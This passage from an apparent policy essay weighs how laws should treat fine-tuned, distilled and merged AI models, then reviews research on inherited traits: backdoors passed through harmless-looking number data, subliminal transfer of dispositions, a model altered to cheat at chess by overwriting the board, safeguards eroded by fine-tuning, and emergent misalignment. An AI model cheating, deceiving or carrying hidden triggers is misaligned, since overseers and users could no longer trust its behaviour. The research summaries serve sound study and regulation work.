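On a broad reading, the original training run is the one that produced the base model, whoever carried it out. F's total then includes all the computing used to train B. Because B passed the threshold on its own, F is a frontier model regardless of how much training was added, and so is every other fine-tune of B, including the hospital's.

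On a narrow reading, "the developer" is a single company, and only the computing it used counts. F is then far below the threshold. The clause would still stop B's developer from splitting its own training into stages and counting each separately.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* both describe the total as including later fine-tuning, but neither specifies whether fine-tuning by someone other than the original developer counts.

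The narrow reading seems better, at least for deciding who has duties. The act separately defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to meet the technical threshold, and F's developer has not. F might count as a frontier model, but only B's developer would be a frontier developer. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes a similar policy, in which developers would exclude the computing used to create open resources that already existed.

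But the narrow reading leaves a large gap. Suppose a company takes an open model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 5 × 10²⁵ of its own. Training the new model took 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, well over California's threshold of 10²⁶, but neither company used that much by itself. The second company would be a provider under the EU criterion because it added more than half of the original amount. New York's amended RAISE Act also counts later fine-tuning, so its courts may face the same question.

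The European rule has a similar gap at a lower level. If someone adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total passes the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, but the addition is only 22 per cent of the original. Hacker and Holweg describe a clause that would have made this modifier a provider, which was in the consultation draft but is not in the final guidelines. They approve of the clause because it stops companies from avoiding the law by dividing the work.

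### Does computing measure change?

The main objection to the one-third criterion is that small amounts of training can greatly alter how a model behaves. Hacker and Holweg point out that developers can remove a model's safeguards with far less computing power than the threshold, and that even innocent fine-tuning on a small dataset can have harmful effects. Some changes involve no training. A company can give a model new standing instructions, or connect it to a library of sensitive documents, without altering its weights.

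This is awkward for how the EU divides responsibility as well as for how it measures change. Someone who strips the safeguards from B stays below the threshold and so has no provider duties. B's developer is still responsible but may not know that the altered version exists.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, considers measuring changes in behaviour directly. A regulator could compare the original and modified models' abilities in different areas, or compare their answers question by question, since models with the same overall score may get different questions right. The amounts of computing and data used in the modification would serve as substitutes that are easier to measure, but experiments would have to establish how well they predict changes in behaviour.

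The study sets no threshold and says there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. The rabbis who disagreed about how closely a kosher animal's offspring had to resemble its mother faced a similar problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues also know of no technique that puts a limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. This undermines the assumption that B's developer can foresee the effects of small modifications.

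The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. It argues that developers, especially small ones, need a test they can apply easily, and that no better one is available yet. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a spokesperson made the same point about the 10²³ threshold. The Commission has promised to keep looking for alternatives.

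Another possible reply is that one third is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the change is significant, so the guidelines leave room to treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. But the FAQ describes the exceptional cases as "specifically" those above one third, so a developer who read it would reasonably conclude that smaller modifications are safe from regulation.

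Hacker and Holweg accept the threshold as a clear line but would add a second test. A modifier below one third would have to consider what its change might cause, and would become a provider if this revealed a major risk. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would normally pass, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Their proposal deals with the stripped safeguards better than the Commission's rule. However, it is much less convenient than counting because somebody has to judge each modification. It is also hard to enforce, since the people most likely to make dangerous changes are the least likely to report them.

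The compute used to modify a model rises with the amount of training data, so it is a fairly good indicator of whether the modifier has added enough new data to justify a new copyright policy and data summary. It is much weaker evidence of whether the model has become more dangerous, which is the risk the systemic-risk duties are meant to address.

### M and E

On the simplest reading of the European criterion, averaging F and X hardly counts as a modification, so B's developer answers for M.

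However, the Commission also says that when a developer combines models' weights, the computing used to train those weights counts toward the new model's total. If the same rule applies to modifications, M's developer, who started with F and merged in X, would have to count the more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train X. The developer would then be far over the one-third threshold without having trained anything. That result seems wrong, because almost all of that computing was used to train B, from which both F and X descend. A sensible regulator would count only the fine-tuning that made X different, but the guidelines do not discuss merging models with a common ancestor.

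Nor would measuring the change help with the ban on X's supplier, because inserting a hidden flaw might take very little computing.

Each of the seven fine-tunes between B and E used less than 2 per cent of the computing used to train B, and together they used 12 per cent. If the records had survived, B's developer would remain responsible for E, seven generations later.

Orrick notes that the guidelines do not specify whether one modifier's successive changes add up. They also do not cover a chain of changes by different modifiers. If seven developers in turn each added slightly less than a third to the computing used for the model they received, the total would grow by a factor of almost (4/3)⁷, or about 7.5. About 87 per cent of the computing in the last model would have come after B, yet no modifier would have crossed the threshold.

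E's records are lost, though. If E's developer cannot find out or estimate how much computing went into the model it started from, one of two substitute thresholds applies. E's own 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds both, so its developer becomes the provider. The European rule therefore gives developers a reason to keep records of a model's ancestry, because proving that the ancestor was large can leave the duties with someone else.

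## The third position: judge the model or its developer, not its ancestry

Regulators could also ignore where a model came from. They could test each model and regulate those that can do something dangerous, or they could put duties on large companies that apply to everything those companies build. A related American proposal would punish developers who copy a model without permission, but wouldn't change the copy's legal status.

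### Testing what a model can do

The best argument for testing is that lawmakers care about a model's abilities, and its ancestry and training compute are imperfect evidence of them. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many of the largest ones at coding and mathematics. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) concludes that SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A test of hacking skill would have treated o1-mini like any other model with the same score.

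A law based on testing would have to name the dangerous abilities, such as attacking a power grid or helping a novice make a biological weapon. For each one, the regulator would choose a set of tasks and a pass mark. Testers would run the model on the tasks many times with the tools a real attacker would have. They would also have to get past the model's refusals, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and other people may remove its safeguards. Any model that reached the pass mark would be covered, even if its developer had only fine-tuned another model for an afternoon.

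Aviation regulators already test modified products. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) explains that a company that alters a certified aircraft in the United States or the EU must obtain a supplemental certificate. The company has to show that the new part is safe and that the whole aircraft is still safe. Minor changes need less scrutiny, and a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. But these regulators start from a design they have already approved, whereas a test that ignored an AI model's ancestry would have to examine every derivative from scratch.

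### What testing costs and what it misses

Testing a modified model could take more computing than modifying it. The hospital in the earlier example used 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to fine-tune a model with 70 billion weights. Suppose a regulator sets 1,000 tasks, testers run the model on each task ten times, and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens. Processing those 10⁹ tokens would take about 2 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times what the hospital used.

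Specialists also have to design the tasks and interpret the results. Williams and colleagues worry about a shortage of experts if many more developers have to produce safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Regulators would also have less time to check each one. A less demanding system might screen models with the general benchmarks that many developers already run, and use the full test only for high scorers.

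Tests can miss an ability that a model has. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in 100 attempts, testers who try 20 times have an 82 per cent chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed.

Abilities can also grow after the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that many models do better when given more computing power to answer a question, so the same weights might fail a short test and pass a longer one. Williams and colleagues cite a study of ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the methods raised benchmark scores more than using five times as much training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. A regulator could allow for such improvements by lowering the score at which regulation applies, but would then cover more harmless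 models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism is that if finding a dangerous ability brings legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for it. The public currently depends on large developers to do much of this testing. A regulator could run the tests itself, or the law could require developers to test models above a certain amount of training compute or if the company is above a certain size. Requiring developers to test is cheaper, but the law would then no longer judge models by their abilities alone.

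Testing resembles conversion to Judaism, in which a person acquires a status through a rabbinic court instead of at birth. The comparison fits best when a test clears a model, because a convert asks for the new status and few developers would ask for extra duties. Both systems also need rules about who may conduct the examination, and Israel's courts and politicians have argued for decades about who may perform conversions. But a woman who converts passes her status to the children she has afterwards, whereas under a pure testing rule every derivative of a tested model would need its own test.

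### Making the company responsible

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to companies instead. Their paper, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in July 2025, includes a sample statute that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration.

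For derivatives, the main attraction is that the law no longer has to define what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety report for each new model, a company has to know whether fine-tuning an existing model, or connecting it to new tools, has produced a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any model it is training, storing or using. It would also report important decisions between these reports, whether or not the result counted as a new model.

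They also raise a case that would be hard for any rule of descent. A developer could use a covered model to discover a better design for AI models, then train a small model with that design. The small model has none of the covered model's weights and did not learn from its answers, but it might not exist without it. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to cover the small model too, and whether it matters if human researchers contributed heavily to the discovery. A company rule avoids the question when one company makes both models.

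Some risks come from the company rather than from any particular model. A foreign government might steal its research secrets, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, whose failures can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast both with drug companies, whose medicines do not usually become more dangerous after leaving the factory.

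The comparison with banks suits models that companies run on their own computers, but it fits less well for models with public weights, which are the source of most derivatives. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the original developer's later carelessness cannot change that copy. Other people can still modify it, and most of them are too small to meet a $1 billion test.

A large company might try to avoid the test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a scheme would be obvious.

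### The $500 million revenue tests

California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act combine a test for models with a test for companies. Both laws apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. The heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes these duties harder to avoid by splitting up a business. In California, smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents.

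Revenue is easy to check, but Williams and colleagues consider a developer's size a poor guide to risk. A large hospital group can earn more than $500 million a year, so without the compute test, the law would cover its fine-tune of B. The revenue test can also miss a well-funded laboratory that spends $2 billion on research before it has much to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover that laboratory, but officials would have to decide which spending counts as AI research.

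SB 53 only partly avoids the problem of defining a new model. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so they still have to judge how much modification is substantial.

A federal law may replace these state tests. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, so both companies and models would be judged.

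### What to ask of people who modify models

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford studied the developers that company tests usually leave out. They worry that these developers can undo the safety work that the law requires of larger companies.

The removal of safeguards can be hard to notice. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-4 follow harmful instructions, and disguised what they were doing. But Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from modified models. They suggest this may be because it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm.

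They compare three ways of responding:

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Put duties on people who modify models | Regulators can act directly against a risky change | The law would cover many small developers, who may know too little about the base model to find its risks |
| Make original developers guard against modifications | The law applies to a few well-resourced companies | They cannot foresee every change, and many precautions do not work once weights are public |
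| Clarify liability law or issue voluntary guidance | Developers face few new rules | Courts usually act after the harm, and developers can ignore guidance |

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now. Governments that regulate original developers should require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. Governments should also investigate harmful incidents to find out whether someone had modified the model, and prepare narrow duties for modifiers in case the other measures fail.

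The duties they sketch would apply only if the base model is already regulated. The modifier must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have another reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on tasks from high-risk fields, or heavy use of computing, perhaps a tenth of the amount that brings an original model under the law. A covered modifier would have to register, then show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken measures to control the risk.

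This closes the European rule's gap for models stripped of their safeguards. If F's developer knowingly removed B's safeguards, it would have duties even though it used only 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of the suggested compute limit.

However, asking whether the base model is regulated makes ancestry matter again. Williams and colleagues accept that a developer could, in theory, turn a weak, unregulated model into a dangerous one, yet that developer would have no duties under the sketch. They want to support the existing rules without extending them to models that nobody regulates. That seems reasonable for a first law, but it would become less so as modifiers get better at improving small models.

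### Punishing the copier

American officials have also considered acting against companies that distil a model without permission. The Next Web reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so each account might have looked like an ordinary busy customer.

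In April 2026, U.S. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It would define a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised use of a closed American model to build or improve another model. The copier must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid such training. Distillation with the owner's permission would remain legal.

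The bill would give the State Department 180 days to identify foreign companies that have carried out such attacks, and the department would then publish a list of them. Other officials would decide whether to restrict exports to later offenders, and the president could freeze the property of any offender. The bill has no rule about the student model. Halakha, by contrast, makes the child of some forbidden unions a mamzer because of what the parents did.

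On 23 April, eight days after the bill was introduced, the White House released a memorandum, NSTM-4, on the same problem. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes the memorandum's accusation that foreign companies, mainly in China, are running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The memorandum commits the government to sharing information with AI companies, helping them develop defences and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable. It is a policy statement and imposes no penalties itself.

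A House committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April, and Just Security noted that Congress might add it to the annual defence bill. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it. If it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In October, Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a milder proposal for official guidance.

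The case for punishing the copier rests on its deception. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, notes that distillation is a standard research tool and argues that Congress should regulate harmful conduct, not the technique. By that standard, H.R. 8283 is too broad. A company's terms of service are a private contract that it can change at any time, so Maldonado would require both account fraud and systematic copying. She also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

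But a student model that is left alone can keep spreading. According to ASIS International, NSTM-4 itself warns that copiers can "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese laboratories pick up the copied abilities from models with public weights. Sanctions on the original copier would not easily reach those laboratories. They might instead affect American companies that have built products on the copier's models, since Just Security expects difficult questions about licences from a sanctioned company. A student model could therefore become legally risky to use even without an official status of its own.

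### Small firms and anonymous uploaders

A company test does not cover a two-person firm that strips the safeguards from a powerful open model and publishes the result. The House Homeland Security Committee has estimated that this costs a few thousand dollars, which suggests that many people could afford it. An anonymous uploader is even harder to regulate, because officials do not know whom to hold responsible.

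Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, regulating large companies might not be enough, and "we do not have any very good answer" to how the law should treat the rest. They still think rules for large companies would be necessary, because the most advanced models would pose new dangers that governments need to understand. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using frontier models for defence.

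A law could also require B's developer to assess how easily others could make B dangerous, as Williams and colleagues recommend, before a small firm gets the weights. If B's developer offers fine-tuning only through its own service, it can check customers, monitor what they do and cut off access. It loses those powers when it publishes the weights, so it has to make the assessment before deciding whether to publish them.

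Liability law can also apply to small firms, since the duty to take reasonable care does not depend on revenue. But an injured person has to find the developer and prove that carelessness caused the harm. A lawsuit is little use against an anonymous developer or a firm that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Testing answers the objection better, because a regulator or a hosting site can test a public model without knowing who made it. The difficulty is deciding which models to test. Even if regulators skipped those with fewer than 200 downloads, roughly 460,000 would remain on the Hub. They would also miss some dangerous models, since a single download may be enough to cause harm.

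### F, D, M and E without their ancestry

Suppose B passes a test for dangerous hacking ability and its developer meets both the $1 billion spending test and the $500 million revenue test. The developers of F, D, M and E are small American firms.

| Model | Capability test | Company tests |
|---|---|---|
| F | Probably covered | Not covered |
| D | Covered if it learned to hack from B | Not covered |
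| M | Probably covered | Not covered |
| E | Depends on its own result | Not covered |

F probably keeps B's hacking ability, so testing would usually give the same result as a rule of descent, at greater expense. The results would differ if F's developer had managed to remove the ability. F would then not be covered under the test, even though it descends from B.

Testing is more useful for D, which both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have missed. If D can hack as well as B, it is covered even though its training budget was small and it doesn't contain B's weights. H.R. 8283 would not apply, because it protects only closed models and B's weights are available to other developers. Even if B were closed, the bill would not cover D's American developer. It could punish a foreign developer, but people could still use D.

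A capability test would show whether M can hack but would reveal little about what the banned supplier contributed to it. If that supplier had hidden a flaw in X, testers who did not know what triggered it might never find it in M. A ban on models published by certain companies would cover X but not M, because another firm made the merge. So if the buyer mainly fears sabotage, neither version is a good substitute for a ban based on origin.

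E is the strongest case for testing, because its lost records do not matter. Testers need only a working copy of the model.

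## What a derivative model really takes from its ancestor

Lawmakers give a model a status because one of its traits worries them. In the invented lineage, B has covered status because it could help someone attack a power grid, and the government refuses to buy X because its supplier may have hidden something in it. If a derivative lacks the worrying trait, its ancestry is a poor reason to regulate it. A legislature that is still drafting a rule can match the rule's scope to its reason, even though many of the Talmud's rabbis refused to extend a law by appealing to its reason.

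Four traits matter most here: capabilities, weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, dispositions and safeguards. Some are passed down more reliably than others, and some pass much more easily when the derivative is built from its ancestor's weights than when it is trained on its ancestor's outputs.

### Capabilities

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that a model already had, which researchers call forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured it in almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 public sets of test questions. They compared the answers to each question before and after training, because a model that learned one fact and forgot another would keep the same average score.

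Some answers change from right to wrong only because the model was guessing. Suppose each question has k options, and the model gets a share a of the questions right before training and b afterwards. Guessing alone should then turn about (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b) of the answers from right to wrong. The first factor is the share the model got right by luck, and the second is the share it gets wrong after training. For a model that guesses at every yes-or-no question, this is 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter of the questions. Harmon and colleagues subtracted this amount before counting anything as forgotten.

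After the correction, most of the models showed low to moderate forgetting, worst in culture and factual knowledge. The sample included DeepSeek's distilled R1 models, which improved greatly in mathematics and logic. Part of the gain may come from drawing out abilities that their Qwen or Llama base models already had. Either way, DeepSeek made these models more capable using only a teacher's outputs, and the teacher belongs to a different family from the Llama students.

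Narrower training can do much more damage. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that general capability scores fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points after fine-tuning on a single task. One small Qwen model acknowledged 99.6 per cent of queries that were not about food before it was fine-tuned on nutrition, and 10.7 per cent afterwards.

The two results are compatible, because Harmon and colleagues mostly studied models that professional developers had trained on broad data. They also cite research suggesting that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt, without erasing its other abilities. If so, a narrow fine-tune of B might fail a hacking test but still have the ability to hack, which another developer could bring out with further training.

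The evidence therefore favours presuming that F has B's dangerous abilities until a careful test shows otherwise. It favours extending that presumption to D only for abilities that B's answers displayed. D could learn to hack from B's answers about network security, but is much less likely to learn this from B's film reviews.

### Weaknesses and hidden backdoors

An adversarial prompt is an input that an attacker has tuned to make a model misbehave. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tan and colleagues that prompts tuned on a base model work better against its fine-tunes than prompts tuned on unrelated models. An attacker could therefore tune prompts on B, whose weights are public, and use them against F even if F's weights are secret.

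Ogawa and colleagues add that weaknesses spread only from parent to child. A flaw that F's developer introduces does not spread back to B or across to X.

Older research on text classifiers, which sort text into categories instead of writing it, suggests how often flaws pass from one model to the next. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) studied chains of models on the Hub. On average, 78.57 per cent of the inputs that fooled a model also fooled the model made from it. The rate was above 60 per cent for four of the six attack methods.

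Fine-tuning can also make a model more vulnerable to attack than its base. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), fine-tuning made GPT-2 3.67 per cent more accurate at recognising hate speech, but attacks on it succeeded 20.4 per cent more often. Across all the tests, attacks became more successful in 83.3 per cent of GPT-2's training runs, compared with 41.7 per cent for Phi-2, a newer model. The models tested are small and old by current standards, but the results are still a reason not to let a fine-tuned model inherit its base's cleared status, since inspecting the base cannot reveal a weakness introduced later.

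A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when a certain trigger appears. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor can pass from one model to another through the first model's outputs. They trained a small Qwen model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then had it continue sequences of numbers. Next, they trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen model on about 90,000 of these sequences, which contained no names or French. They repeated the whole procedure three times.

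The students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5 per cent for their teachers. The students never answered in French for prompts with men's names or no names. The rate for women's names ranged from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent across the three students, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next number, which carry more information than the numbers it chose. When Dubiński and colleagues gave another student only the chosen numbers, it needed 50 times as much data and reached 17.0 per cent at best. A supplier could in principle pass on a backdoor through data that looks harmless to an inspector. But every student in this experiment started from the teacher's base model, and the experiment did not test whether a backdoor in X would survive another company's fine-tuning.

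Knowing a model's ancestry can also help inspectors find a backdoor. Ogawa and colleagues cite a detection method that compares a fine-tune with the weights of its base model and works less well without those weights. Inspectors could use it on F, but it would be harder to use on E because E's records are lost. This is a practical argument for the list of ancestors that section 1652 would require from military contractors.

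### Dispositions and subliminal learning

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as praising a government or cheating when a task allows it. A student model can learn a disposition from answers that display it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can also learn one from answers that don't display it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual subliminal learning experiment. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without telling it about cats. Then they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

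The result depends heavily on the student's base model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on one million number sequences written by a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 per cent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few per cent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another family of open models. An OLMo student whose Qwen teacher had a preference for cats named them 1.7 per cent of the time, against 1.5 per cent before training.

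*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises a theoretical explanation that Cloud and colleagues proposed. Under suitable conditions, learning from a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights closer to the teacher. A simplified version of the explanation takes only a few lines.

Write the teacher as B + t, where t is the change that gave it the trait, and start the student at B. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from B's by about Jt. One small training step to reduce the square of that gap moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJt, where η sets the size of the step and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this movement and t is

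t · ηJᵀJt = η|Jt|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher, or not at all, even if every prompt is about numbers. A student with other starting weights has a different J, so the algebra gives no reason to expect the same movement.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that teacher and student must have the same starting weights. Experiments by Tang and colleagues contradict this. The team varied what teacher and student had in common, working mainly with Pythia, a set of small research models whose developers published several versions. In their table, "starting weights" means the random numbers a model has before any training. The middle column counts the students that favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and the last column gives the typical gain among those students.

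| What teacher and student share | Students above every comparison student | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Neither, and different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

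The trait sometimes crossed between unrelated models, more often than chance would explain, but the typical effect was small.

A shared base mattered less in a second set of experiments, in which the student wrote text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But the probabilities included those for animal names, so the preference was not well hidden. When Tang and colleagues removed those names in one test between two sizes of Pythia, almost none of the preference passed. A developer who has only the teacher's text cannot use this method.

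Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the adapter and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions that precede a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in 12.9 per cent without them. Tang and colleagues later produced the effect in Pythia while fine-tuning all the weights, so it does not require adapters, but it seems unreliable, at least for simple preferences.

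Dubiński and colleagues showed that more worrying tendencies can pass in the same way. They adjusted the internal calculations of a Qwen model so that it cheated at chess, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, while the original model did so in 10.9 per cent. Students of unadjusted teachers cheated no more than the original.

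They also transferred a skill. A teacher model that was good at counting letters answered 11,000 unrelated questions, and training on those answers raised a student model's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent. The same kind of experiment failed with a student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, which scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for a comparison student. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9 per cent, so it was able to learn the skill.

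These results suggest that a rule about distillation should consider whether the teacher and student descend from the same base model, which neither SB 1047 nor section 1651 does. Outputs carry hidden traits best when they do. Perplexity's Llama model does not share a base model with its teacher, so a hidden tendency in the teacher would probably reach it weakly, if at all. It could still learn a tendency displayed in the teacher's answers by training on them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also reviews earlier work suggesting that prose carries traits across model families better than numbers do.

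### Safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and to behave cautiously in other ways. Later training seems to weaken these safeguards more than it weakens knowledge, even when the later developer does not intend to weaken them. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding that harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51 per cent in models of the standard design.

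*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured several kinds of change in seven models, with up to 80 billion weights, after training on legal or medical material. The clearest changes were in default behaviour, consistency over several exchanges, and robustness, which means giving good answers when a question is asked in a different form or language. Factual knowledge was not the main loss. After legal training, an 80-billion-weight Qwen model scored 0.4 per cent higher on a test of knowledge but 16.4 per cent lower on robustness across languages.

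Fine-tuning on example answers did the most damage, while training on pairs of better and worse answers did less and sometimes restored what the model had lost. Thede and colleagues counted refusals of unsafe requests as default behaviour, but that category also covers traits such as answer length, so their result supports the claim about safeguards only indirectly.

Safeguards may be easy to lose in further training partly because developers usually add them late. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested an OLMo model on 50,000 examples from its later training, before and after further training on chemistry. The model forgot least about the examples that were already familiar to its earliest version. The same pattern might apply to safeguards, though the test did not examine them separately.

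If a regulator cleared base model B partly because it refuses dangerous requests, descent from B is weak evidence that its derivative F refuses them too. F is more likely to keep B's abilities than its refusals. A law that passed B's duties on to F but required F's developer to apply for a new clearance would fit both findings.

### Emergent misalignment

The European Commission's one-third criterion assumes that training that uses little computing power usually changes a model little. Emergent misalignment is the best evidence against that assumption. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money.

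The first reports overstated how often the effect occurred. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected afterwards, but only 6 per cent of the time on the 48 they had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models. They trained each model twice on flawed code and twice on secure code, and compared how it completed 240 neutral sentences. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, became clearly worse both times.

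Each run used 5,400 examples, which is 5.4 million tokens even at 1,000 tokens per example. The modifier in the Commission's worked example would need about a million times as many tokens to reach the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem, because two fine-tunes can use about the same amount of computing and differ greatly in how they behave. In the larger experiment, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested the results for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, with 3,202 test items. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a comparison model with the same prompts and settings but good answers. The comparison models hardly changed.

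To compare models that started at different levels, Domingues and colleagues expressed each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse. If bad behaviour rises from a rate r to r′, the score is

Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

A rise from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5, because it is 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and around 0.2 for four others. But capability scores moved by less than 2 percentage points in six of the eight models, so a regulator who tested only capabilities would have missed most of the change.

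The two newest models, Google's Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, scoring 0.079 and 0.001. Newer models may resist the effect better, but Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters had less influence on the Qwen model because of its unusual design. They trained each combination only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

Researchers disagree about which models are most at risk. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects only above 200 billion weights, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. Training data probably explains part of the difference, since flawed code seems to be a fairly weak trigger in small models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent on 168 unrelated prompts after narrow fine-tuning in medicine, finance and sport respectively.

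Developers can often avoid the effect. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93.3 per cent of its new task by step 8 of 40, before any significant misalignment appeared. Repairing a model afterwards is less dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that about 40 good examples seemed to cure a misaligned Qwen model, but the rapid cure largely disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites evidence that three common remedies reduce bad behaviour but leave some of it hidden until certain prompts appear.

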